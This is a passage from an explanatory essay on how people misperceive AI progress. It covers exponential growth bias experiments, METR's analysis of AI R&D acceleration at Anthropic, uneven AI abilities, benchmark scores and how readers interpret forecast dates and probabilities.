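In the second experiment, a random half of the participants first read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase. Their guesses curved upwards more, and they were more supportive of social distancing. In the third, everyone learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the total 15 days later. Some guessed the total directly, while others with the same information first made four intermediate guesses, one for every three days, which gave them a reason to apply the doubling repeatedly. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and they supported distancing and a lockdown more strongly.

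People's estimates also depend on how growth is expressed. *Intuition and exponential growth* (Schonger and Sele, 2021) described an outbreak of 974 cases growing by 26% a day. After 30 days it would reach 999,253 cases, but the median guess was 15,000. The same growth can be expressed as doubling every three days, which makes the answer much easier to work out because ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (Schonger and Sele, 2020) found that giving the doubling time reduced people's tendency to underestimate growth. AI forecasters usually report doubling times already, which should help their readers.

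People can know about the bias and still show it. In the 2020 experiment, 83% of those who saw a growth rate and 91% of those who saw a doubling time expected other participants to guess too low, and then guessed too low themselves. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019) found in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that how much people were willing to pay for help with the arithmetic had little to do with how much the help would improve their answers.

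These experiments apply only partly to AI. What counts as a case of COVID-19 doesn't change from one day to the next, and participants could check their guesses against official figures within days. AI progress takes months or years to double, and people disagree about what to count.

### Tests on AI

*Unaware or Unaccepting* (2018), a doctoral dissertation by the business-school researcher Nathan Meikle, tests whether the bias affects beliefs about AI. It reports six studies of Americans recruited online. In the first, on September 19, 2017, 213 people estimated the year in which computers or robots would manage each of 12 tasks, or had already managed it. Meikle chose four tasks that computers had done, four that they had arguably done and four that they had not.

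| Task | Status in 2017, according to Meikle | Median answer | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human at matching images | Done in 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | Done in 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional poker player | Done in 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | Done in 2017 | 2020 | 5% |
| Translate as well as people | Arguably done | 2025 | 15% |
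| Write programs comparable to people's | Arguably done | 2030 | 15% |
| Write a blockbuster screenplay | Not done | Never | 52% |
| Found a religion | Not done | Never | 73% |

The median participant gave future dates for all four feats that AI had already accomplished. These answers record opinion five years before ChatGPT, so they are not a guide to what people expect now. They are also weak evidence of exponential growth bias, because participants did not see a growth rate or extend a curve. For example, a computer program called Libratus had beaten four poker professionals in a 20-day tournament that year. Anyone who had missed the news would probably have given a later date, however well they understood compound growth.

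In his second study, Meikle asked 388 lay people when AI would reach one of two milestones. He expected them to give later dates than experts, but they gave earlier ones. For machines that could do most human professions as well as a typical person, the median participant gave a 50% chance by 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer passing an hour-long Turing test, in which a person chats by text and cannot tell whether the other side is human, the lay median was 2030 and the expert median 2040. The comparison is rough because the experts had answered several years earlier, one group of them in 2009, but the lay dates were certainly not later. People who are poor at extending a curve can still expect AI soon, perhaps because they don't use a curve to form that expectation.

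The third study, by Meikle, measured the bias directly by asking 455 people what a $1 deposit would grow to in 20 and 40 years at one of six annual rates. At 10%, 61% of participants guessed too low for year 20 and 79% for year 40. At 50%, 98% guessed too low for year 20 and everyone did for year 40. At 25%, the deposit would be worth $7,523 after 40 years, and the median guess missed by $7,473. Meikle concluded that accuracy gets worse as growth gets faster. This is partly because the errors were measured in dollars, which can be larger when the right answer is larger, but the share of people who guessed too low also rose with the growth rate, and that measure does not have this problem.

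Even people who study exponential growth bias can get the numbers wrong. In 2024, the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds* quoted Meikle, by then at the university, explaining the bias with an old puzzle in which someone chooses between a billion dollars and a penny doubled 64 times. He is quoted as saying that the penny becomes more than 184 billion dollars, but the correct figure is 184 quadrillion, a million times as much. The legend of the chessboard, on which each square holds twice as many grains as the last, provides a check. The legal scholars Teichman and Zamir (2022) put the total at 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains, one fewer than the number of pennies. A penny would reach 184 billion dollars after about 44 doublings, so the quoted figure leaves out the last 20. Nobody noticed the error, probably because 184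 billion dollars still seems large enough to make the point.

### Unwelcome conclusions

People may also resist a conclusion because they dislike it, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. In Meikle's fourth study, 802 participants chose how many times more intelligent people are than computers, or the reverse, and how fast computers improve each year. They then saw what their answers implied for 50 years later. For example, someone who chose 1,000 times in favor of people and 50% annual growth saw that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than people. Participants rated their agreement with the result from 1 to 7. A random half answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of people.

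Average agreement was 4.29 when computers overtook humans and 4.54 when they overtook chimpanzees. Among the 318 participants who had chosen annual growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 for humans and 4.89 for chimpanzees. The chimpanzee group is a useful control because those participants faced equally strange numbers, but their own species was not the one overtaken. Since 4.29 is slightly above the midpoint of the scale, participants in the human group were less ready to accept the conclusion but did not, on average, reject it. The two groups could also choose different starting points, so the implications they rated were not necessarily equally extreme.

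*Unaware and Unaccepting*, a 2024 paper by Meikle and Bonner based on two experiments with several hundred Americans, reached the same conclusion. According to the University of Kansas, it found that people reject unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. Meikle thinks most people believe AI will not surpass human intelligence because they do not want it to. Another possible explanation is that people casually picked a growth rate from a list, saw that it implied something absurd and concluded that the rate was wrong, which would be a sensible way to check an assumption. The gap between humans and chimpanzees in the dissertation suggests that this does not fully explain the result, but the gap is small.

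The dissertation's fifth study tested whether a forecast's stated consequences affect how much people agree with it. Its 639 participants read predictions, such as that computers would be able to do most of today's human tasks by 2060. Some versions stopped there, some added that people would be free to pursue their passions, and others added that mass unemployment would follow. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the plain predictions, 4.15 for the pleasant ones and 3.66 for the unpleasant ones. Participants might have accepted the technical forecast and doubted only that unemployment would follow, though the pleasant versions also added a debatable consequence without lowering agreement. Since the pleasant consequences did not raise agreement either, the study gives no sign that hope makes people expect faster progress.

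In the sixth study, Meikle tested whether the two biases interact. He told 909 people that computers would help with, or replace, 50,000 of 125 million American jobs in 2018, and varied how the number would grow. If it rose by 50,000 a year, computers would reach essentially all jobs in 4516, and if it rose by 10% a year, in 2101. Meikle gave 2055 for growth of 50% a year, but the number would pass 125 million in 2038. Participants were less willing to accept bad outcomes than good ones (3.48 against 4.09), and less willing to accept the result of fast growth than of slow growth (3.63 against 3.99). Fast growth did not make them significantly more resistant to bad outcomes in particular. This suggests that explaining the arithmetic better may not also reduce people's reluctance to accept bad outcomes.

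### What the axis does

A logarithmic axis turns steady doubling into a straight line. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) had 521 people continue patterns of dots and found that their extrapolations of linear trends were precise and largely unbiased. A logarithmic chart therefore replaces a task people do badly, extending an exponential curve, with one they do well, at least until they have to convert the line back into hours or cases.

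In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) tested how people extrapolate COVID-19 curves. People underestimated growth most when the chart had a linear axis and showed the outbreak alongside a more advanced one. A linear axis tall enough for the larger outbreak flattens the early part of the smaller one, so fast growth looks slow. Estimates from logarithmic charts were much more accurate, and showing the more advanced outbreak did not affect them. These estimates were accurate for growth of around 31% a day but may be less accurate at other rates.

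*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023) reports an experiment in which people described growth more easily from a linear chart but predicted it better from a logarithmic one. They guessed too low with the linear chart and too high with the logarithmic one. A short lesson improved their performance with both, especially among people with more mathematical education. Putting METR's graph on a logarithmic axis should therefore reduce underestimation, the most common error, but some readers may guess too high instead.

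Logarithmic charts can also hide a change in growth rate. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd plotted the revenue of leading AI companies on a logarithmic axis and remarked that the line looked "pretty linear". Yet revenue had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. The line's slope had risen by about 80% from the first year to the last, which is hard to see by eye. Todd attributed the rise to Anthropic's increasing share of the total, since Anthropic was growing 10-fold a year and OpenAI 3- to 4-fold. Anyone extending the combined line has to judge whether Anthropic can keep up its own rate, which the chart doesn't show.

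### Which models and which line

The person who draws a trend line decides where it starts, which systems it includes and whether it may bend. A chart METR published in November 2026 shows how much these decisions matter. It appears in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up the company's research. The chart plots Anthropic's models on AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. A straight line on this index corresponds to a constant doubling time for the time horizon, and a steeper line means a shorter doubling time.

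METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

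dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, redrew the chart in several ways, out of concern that METR's trend lines framed the data too strongly. One version has no lines at all. Another shows only models that the public can use, and a third only Anthropic's Opus models. dprkay then fitted lines that allow for a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger type of model. With the jump included, progress afterwards was 1.63 times as fast as before. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised this to 1.69.

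A jump and a change of slope are hard to tell apart at first but lead to very different forecasts. Suppose an index normally gains 15 points a year. In one scenario, it jumps by 6 points and then continues at the old pace. In the other, the pace simply rises to 29 points a year. After five months, the index has gained about 12 points either way. After two years, it has gained 36 points in the first scenario and 58 in the second.

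Unreleased internal models helped METR distinguish these possibilities. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit, and suspects that progress was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently. dprkay's line for recent Opus models is steeper than the Mythos line, at 34.8 points a year against 27 to 29. The two lines would soon cross if extended, so at least one of them has to bend.

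Where the bend is placed can matter even more than which models are included. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic estimated that its progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. The later starting point leaves very few models to fit, and the jump to Mythos dominates the result.

Software can find which of several curves best fits the data, but a person has to supply the curves. When the research group Epoch AI tested whether AI capabilities had accelerated, it fitted seven kinds of curve to the same data. One was a single straight line, another gave reasoning models a separate line, and others curved upwards at different rates. Epoch AI constrained four of the curves so that they could accelerate but not slow down, which is reasonable in a test for acceleration. A reader who wants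 to know whether progress will flatten would need a different set.

In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, Fox advises policymakers to watch the slope of METR's curve more than its current level. The slope over the past year is hard to judge because it depends on a handful of models, and careful analysts disagree about how much it changed.

### Extending a line too far

The opposite error to exponential growth bias is to assume that a growth rate will persist without asking what causes it. After METR's report, Cotra wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. She took this possibility seriously, but instead of just extrapolating, she worked out what would have to be happening inside Anthropic to double the pace.

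In Cotra's model, AI capability depends on training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so their growth rates add. If software supplied half of the earlier growth and compute kept growing at the same rate, software progress would have to be three times as fast to double the total growth rate (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If software supplied two-thirds, it would have to be 2.5 times as fast. Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

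Software progress depends on researchers' work and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumed the two matter equally, so progress is proportional to the square root of their product. If experiment compute is unchanged, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much effective labour. Because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raised her estimate of the current multiple to roughly 10, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic staff informally reported a multiple of about 12.

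Readers can use the same breakdown to check whether the trend is likely to continue. If AI keeps multiplying the researchers' effective labour, growth could speed up. If experiments run short of compute, or new ideas become much harder to find, growth could slow. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders cannot judge how strong this evidence is.

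Some of the inputs cannot keep growing at their recent rates. dprkay read OpenAI's charts as showing that AI spending per researcher among the company's heaviest users doubled between July 10 and August 15, 2026, to $7,500 a day. Five more doublings at that pace would take six months and bring the figure to $240,000 a day. Price cuts could delay this. dprkay also doubts that companies can again double the share of training compute they use for reinforcement learning, because that share may already be very high.

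A curve that will eventually level off can look exponential for a long time. In the standard S-shaped (logistic) curve, growth slows as the quantity approaches a ceiling. The curve is 1% below the exponential it started out following when it reaches 1% of the ceiling, 10% below at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below at the halfway point. A 10% gap would be invisible with error ranges as wide as METR's, and a few noisy measurements might not reveal even the 50% gap.

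Confident predictions of a plateau are as risky as confident predictions of endless growth. FAI's *Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (2026), an essay from an American think tank, describes a preprint by University of Pennsylvania researchers who argued that METR's trend was an S-curve about to level off. On the day it appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the trend. The essay treats this as an example of "exponential blindness". The releases showed that the predicted plateau had not arrived, but not that it never will. Expecting growth to slow is not necessarily a mathematical mistake. Schonger and Sele note that most real exponential processes face some limit, and that a logistic model may be more appropriate in the long run. In the laboratory, participants who expect a slowdown get the question wrong because the experimenter has decided that growth continues.

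A measured trend can also continue while its meaning changes. dprkay suggests that the Epoch Capabilities Index may tend to produce straight lines by itself, because developers design new benchmarks in response to what the latest models can do. Much of METR's evidence on Anthropic comes from tasks with clear answers, so twice the progress on the index need not mean twice the progress in less well-defined work. Meikle's fourth study is an extreme case, since no scale exists on which a computer could be 600,000 times more intelligent than a person. This gave participants a good reason to hesitate at that number, apart from any hurt pride.

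### When each error is likely

People are most likely to underestimate growth when they see raw numbers or a linear axis, when growth is fast, and when they have to say how large something will be several years ahead. They have less trouble with questions about dates. Schonger and Sele found that people judged better when they estimated how much time a measure would gain than how many cases it would avoid. The example at the start of this section shows why. Someone who expects 12 hours in two years instead of 54 is too low by a factor of 4.5, but the exponential path passes 12 hours after about nine months, so their date for 12 hours is only 15 months late. Since the public mostly hears about AI in terms of dates, exponential growth bias may distort the public's timelines less than the laboratory results suggest.

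Extrapolation is more likely to overshoot when the line rests on a few recent points, when the causes of the growth are running into limits, or when the chart measures something narrower than the prediction. For example, Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would drive 90% of the miles in the United States. Russell, who called himself more pessimistic than most experts, said it probably would not happen until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 lay people was 2055, which Meikle took as a sign that they underestimated technology. At the end of 2025, people still did nearly all the driving, so the lay answer may prove more accurate.

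The Human Genome Project progressed much faster than its early pace suggested. Meikle recounts that in 1990 biochemists set out to decode the genome within 15 years, having decoded one ten-thousandth of it the year before. At that rate, the work would have taken thousands of years. They finished in 13, about as long as it would take if the pace doubled every year. They knew that computing was getting cheaper and that each stretch of DNA was much like the last. In driving, by contrast, handling an easy mile on a motorway is little evidence of being able to handle the hardest mile in a city.

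## How people infer AI ability from scores, demonstrations and mistakes

Most people see too little of an AI system to measure what it can do, so they infer its abilities from a single result, such as an exam it passed or a silly mistake it made. This works fairly well with people, because someone who can solve a differential equation can almost certainly add two fractions. But an AI system's success on a hard task often isn't good evidence that it can do easier ones. An early version of ChatGPT passed an MBA course at the Wharton business school, yet ChatGPT also miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". Researchers call this uneven pattern of abilities a "jagged frontier".

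A human programmer can usually load a dishwasher too, but AI's abilities remain uneven despite progress. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, even though AI agents' scores on software tests have risen sharply.

### Judging AI by what people find hard

In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) tested whether people show "human projection", the expectation that AI will struggle with the same tasks as humans do. In their model, an observer assumes that an AI system has a single level of ability, θ, and that each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance of success, p(θ, δ), rises with ability and falls with difficulty. Success is stronger evidence of high ability when the task is hard, and failure is stronger evidence of low ability when the task is easy.

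Suppose a strong student solves 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while a weak student solves 80% and 15%. If a teacher doesn't know which of them wrote an answer, a correct answer to a hard problem multiplies the odds that it was the strong student by 4 (60/15), but a correct answer to an easy one multiplies them by only about 1.2. A wrong answer to an easy problem multiplies the odds that it was the weak student by 10 (20/2), compared with about 2 for a hard problem.

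This reasoning is sound for students, and standardised tests rely on it. It goes wrong for AI if the observer has the wrong idea of which tasks are hard. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that the observer perceives as

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × AI difficulty

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. At 0, the observer knows what is hard for the AI. At 1, the observer treats it like a person.

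The researchers took 414 multiple-choice maths problems from TIMSS, an international school test, and measured each one's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, tested on the same problems in August 2023, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for people, but its accuracy was unrelated to how difficult people found the problems. It failed about a fifth of them at every difficulty level, including ones that almost everyone could solve.

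Participants then attempted ten problems each and estimated the chance that another party had answered them correctly, with a bonus for accuracy. The other party was a randomly chosen person for 222 participants and ChatGPT for 911. For every 10-percentage-point increase in a problem's difficulty for humans, estimates fell by 6.5 percentage points for the person and 3.2 for ChatGPT. Participants expected difficulty to affect ChatGPT less than a person, but they still wrongly expected it to do much worse on harder problems.

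Their average estimate for ChatGPT was 80%, almost exactly right. But they gave it about a 90% chance of solving the easiest problems and 65% for the hardest, when the true figure was around 80% for both. The same assumption caused both errors, which a survey asking only about overall performance would have missed.

In the next part, about 800 participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw its answer to a different problem, and then revised their estimate. Seeing a correct answer raised the estimate about 13 points more when the problem was one of the hardest than when it was one of the easiest. Seeing a wrong answer lowered it about 5 points more when the problem was easy. Both differences fit the model.

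ChatGPT 3.5 is long out of date, and current models would presumably solve nearly all of these problems, so the experiment is better evidence of how people reason than of what AI can do. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection irrational, because people who know little about AI have few better starting points. How far projection misleads them depends on the tasks. AI succeeds less often on METR's software tasks that take humans longer, so a reader who judged difficulty by human standards would make smaller errors there.

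### Deciding when to use AI

Misjudging which tasks suit AI can lead people to use it for everything or for nothing. In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave participants two kinds of maths problem. People solved 78% of the easy ones and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of both. Participants made 60 practice choices between a person and the AI, and saw after each one whether their choice had succeeded. They then decided who should solve ten more problems of each kind. Leaving all 20 to people would give about 10 correct answers, and leaving them all to the AI about 13. Leaving the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI would give the most, about 14.

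The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if being typed. Another 58 saw a "black box" without human features. In the Morgan group, 34% chose the AI for everything, compared with 15% in the black box group. Only 55% of the Morgan group made the best choice, compared with 73% of the black box group. A human-like presentation seems to encourage people to assume human-like abilities. But an earlier, larger sample of 309 people showed only the first effect. The black box raised the share making the best choice only after the researchers labelled the problems as grade-school or high-school level, so the evidence for that effect is weaker.

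Dreyfuss and Raux also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org. Dewey matches each question to a stored one and shows an answer that the website's staff have checked, rather than writing its own. When the match is wrong, the parent gets sound advice on the wrong subject. For example, a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install the seat, or on the best brand of baby food. Both answers are equally useless, but the second is much stranger because a person could plausibly have misunderstood the question only in the first way.

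The researchers searched real conversations for pairs of failures like this, in which parents rated both answers as equally useless but one as a more reasonable misunderstanding. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three good answers followed by two bad ones. A random half saw reasonable mistakes, and the rest saw strange ones. The strange mistakes lowered estimates of Dewey's accuracy by 80% more than the reasonable ones did, and lowered trust by 75% more.

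At the end, participants chose between a link to Dewey and a link to a list of parenting articles. Of those who saw the strange mistakes, 39% chose Dewey, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group and 3.3% of the second used it. Those percentages represent only about 6 and 15 people, so the choice of link is firmer evidence. Dewey measures text similarity differently than people do, so a bizarre mismatch doesn't mean it usually fails. Its users found most of its answers very useful.

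### From one answer to the next

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise across 79 kinds of task, from arithmetic to law and moral philosophy. Participants estimated the chance that an unnamed language model would answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered another question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 such judgements.

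For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change people's beliefs about the other. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, did not affect their beliefs about arithmetic. When people did generalise, they were consistent enough for a small language model to predict which pairs would change their beliefs. The model also predicted that people would revise their estimates more often after a wrong answer (46% of the time) than after a right one (32%). For example, a wrong answer to a basic question about colour would change beliefs about a complex chemistry question, but a right answer would hardly affect them.

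This way of generalising can make a better model less useful. Vafa and colleagues describe one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is simpler. A user who understands the first model's limits uses it only for arithmetic and gets only right answers. The same user may conclude that the second model can do all maths, use it for all three subjects, and get wrong answers in single-variable calculus.

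To see whether this happens with real models, the researchers combined their model of human beliefs with the actual answers of eight language models. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted people's expectations best, scoring 0.569 out of 1. When each wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, behind much smaller models. However, the best model in that test scored only 0.392, and the human beliefs were simulated. The result supports a warning about overconfidence in capable models, but it does not support preferring weak ones.

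People also carry beliefs from one use of AI to the next. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people worked with a simulated assistant on grammar, travel planning and questions about images. The researchers fixed its accuracy at 30%, 60% and 90% respectively and showed participants the correct answer after every attempt. A participant whose belief in the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with a belief 3 to 4 points higher. The researchers treat this as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. Some carry-over may be reasonable outside the laboratory, since a model that is better at one thing is often better at others.

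Within each task, participants moved their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as they should have, given how certain they were at the start. Suppose someone believes that an assistant is right 60% of the time, and is as sure of this as if they had already seen four of its answers. One wrong answer should lower their estimate to 48%, but someone who adjusts half as far would lower it only to 54%.

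In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether mistakes on easy tasks also put people off using AI. The 577 American participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and make one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. It was 23 cents when the errors were on easy diagrams and 25 when they were on hard ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

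This result limits the earlier finding but does not overturn it. Participants saw ten results and a summary instead of a single surprising answer, and the errors followed an obvious pattern. Errors on easy tasks did reduce how useful people expected AI to be in general, and in one exploratory analysis they lowered bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept strange patterns of ability as long as they can see the pattern, which a headline or screenshot rarely shows.

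Bids were also only 6 cents lower after five errors than after one. Someone who took the displayed success rate as their own chance of winning would have bid 20 cents less. Participants had to write their own prompts for new diagrams, so they had some reason to think their chance of winning differed from the displayed rate.

### Exams, medals, theorems and foolish mistakes

A few exam questions can test a person's understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5. All of that person's haikus will be wrong in the same way, so one question exposes the mistake. An AI system that misunderstands things in ways people don't can answer the exam questions correctly and still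 lack the ability the exam is meant to test.

Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then wrote lines that didn't rhyme. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time, but even after a correct definition they failed 40% of the time to produce an example that met set conditions. They also got about 28% of the questions on recognising examples wrong, which the researchers report as a 55% failure rate because their scale counts random guessing as 100%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates do not describe current models.

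If a model scores 95% on a fair sample of bar exam questions, it will probably score about 95% on other questions of the same kind. The score doesn't measure whether the model can advise a client who has left out half the facts. An experienced lawyer may find the client's problem easier than the exam, but the model may not.

An olympiad medal is strong evidence that an AI system can solve difficult, self-contained maths problems. A new theorem is stronger evidence, because the system cannot have copied a proof that nobody had found. People who dismiss such a theorem as memorisation underestimate AI. It would be an overestimate, though, to conclude that the system can do everything mathematicians find easier than proving theorems, such as judging which question would interest a colleague or arranging a seminar.

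A foolish mistake leads people to underestimate an AI system, because a person who fails at something simple usually can't do harder things. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a 2015 experiment in which people avoided a forecasting algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when they had also seen it outperform a human forecaster. Simple mistakes are a reason for concern when every answer must be right, but they don't show that the system's more impressive results were flukes.

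Two readers can therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same assumption, that tasks harder for people are also harder for AI. One reads about the theorem and trusts a chatbot with simple arithmetic without checking it. The other sees a chatbot get the arithmetic wrong and decides that the theorem must be hype.

### Percentage scores

Benchmark scores average many results, but they can still mislead because equal steps in ability do not produce equal steps in percentage points. People often compare scores by the odds of success, the number of right answers for each wrong one. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, from 1:49 to 1:24. So do rises from 10% to 20% (1:9 to 1:4) and from 98% to 99% (49:1 to 99:1).

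Suppose a model starts at 2% and its odds of success double every three months. Its progress is perfectly steady on this measure, but its score is not:

| Time | Score | Gain over the past six months |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 2% | |
| 6 months | 8% | 6 points |
| 12 months | 25% | 17 points |
| 18 months | 57% | 32 points |
| 24 months | 84% | 27 points |
| 30 months | 95% | 11 points |
| 36 months | 99% | 3 points |

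A reader who saw these scores on a chart might conclude that AI was useless at first, made a sudden breakthrough and then stopped improving. But the scores level off because a model cannot score more than 100%, however much better it becomes. They may level off slightly lower if the marking key contains wrong answers. Testers need harder questions to find out whether progress has stopped.

Small gains near the top can also matter a great deal. A model that goes from 98% to 99% accuracy makes half as many errors. If a job has 50 steps and a single error ruins it, the chance of finishing rises from 36% to 61%, assuming errors are independent and the model can't correct them.

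At very low scores, a gain may also be due to chance, since a rise from 2% to 4% on a 100-question test is only two more correct answers. The odds are also only one possible measure of progress. If the last few questions are far harder than the rest, the final points may take much more improvement than the table suggests.

### Does personal use correct the picture?

People who use AI see many results instead of one, and they can often tell whether the output is good when it concerns their own work. This should make their beliefs more accurate, at least about the tasks they try. But they may choose unrepresentative tasks, miss errors or misremember how much the AI helped.

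*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (2026) compared predicted and actual completion times for 24 short tasks. Participants expected AI to speed up 18 of them, but it significantly sped up only three: finding ten words similar to "enjoy", summarising a long article and editing a long text. AI saved an average of 26 seconds on difficult tasks but no measurable time on easy ones, although it may have reduced the effort they took.

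People can also misjudge how much they use AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), almost nobody said they would use AI to find one synonym for "enjoy", but 54% did. When asked which day comes two days after Monday, 21% used AI. Experience is a poor guide if people don't notice how often they rely on AI or what they gain from it.

Users who give AI only tasks they already consider safe may also fail to discover that a newer model can do others. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), by the economist Joshua Gans, calls this an "abstention trap." Someone who gave up on AI for spreadsheets two years ago may still think it can't handle them.

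The same model explains why users can encounter more errors than they would expect from the average gap in an AI system's knowledge. Suppose a subject is a line 10 units long, and the system has one gap of 1 unit and another of 9. The average gap is 5 units, but a random question has a 90% chance of falling in the larger one, so the average gap that users encounter is 8.2 units. A frustrated user may be right about their own experience even if the system's published figures are correct.

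The Economic Index Survey, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, is the largest recent source on what users think AI can do in their own jobs. About 9,700 users of Anthropic's Claude models estimated what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own now and in 12 months, choosing from five bands that ranged from "almost none" to "nearly all". Close to six in ten chose a higher band for the following year, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

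These respondents do not represent workers in general. Anthropic excluded people with fewer than five recent sessions, and about 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees. Only 12% were women. The survey also did not test whether the AI could do the tasks. Anthropic found that respondents' figures were higher than a measure of how often people use Claude for the tasks in each occupation, and lower than estimates of what a language model could do in theory. The figures are plausible, but they could still be far off.

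Job experience and experience with AI seem to have opposite effects on how much people think AI can do. People with at least 15 years of work experience gave estimates of the share of tasks AI could do that were about 10 percentage points lower than those of people in their first year. When Anthropic asked which tasks AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned ones that need judgement and knowledge of the context. Experienced workers may see difficulties that beginners overlook, or they may do harder work.

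By contrast, people who handed over whole tasks to Claude gave higher estimates than those who worked through tasks with it step by step. They may have learned from seeing it finish the work, or they may have delegated more because they already believed in it. The survey can't separate these explanations. Most respondents (86%) also said that AI had made them faster, but the experiment on completion times is a reason not to take such reports at face value.

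Expectations of progress varied much less than views of what AI can do now. People in occupations where AI already does a lot expected about the same increase over the next year as people in occupations where it does little. In Anthropic's example, a software engineer and a construction manager expect similar progress in their own fields. Because their experience with AI has been very different, this similarity suggests that they base their forecasts less on that experience than on a general belief about how fast AI is improving. It could also mean that they correctly foresee broad improvement.

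## How people read dates, probabilities and error ranges

People base much of what they believe about the pace of AI on dates they have heard, such as "AGI by 2030". Forecasters usually use such a date to summarize many possible dates, but readers often treat it as fixed.

### What "a 50% chance by 2035" means

A forecaster who gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 should be equally willing to bet for or against it at even odds. If they make many forecasts at 50%, about half of the events should happen by the stated dates. The AGI forecast does not single out 2035 as the year of arrival, so AGI could arrive in 2028 or 2060 without contradicting it.

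Many readers treat the year named in a forecast as a promise and consider the forecast refuted if the year passes without the event. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought in March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that academics may hope people will understand a named year as a median, but that most people understand it as the time when they may start complaining that the event hasn't happened.

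Readers also round probabilities to yes or no. Before the 2016 US presidential election, the website FiveThirtyEight gave Donald Trump a 29% chance of winning, and many people later said it had wrongly predicted a Clinton victory. Events with a 29% chance happen more than a quarter of the time. Ord gives the example of a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

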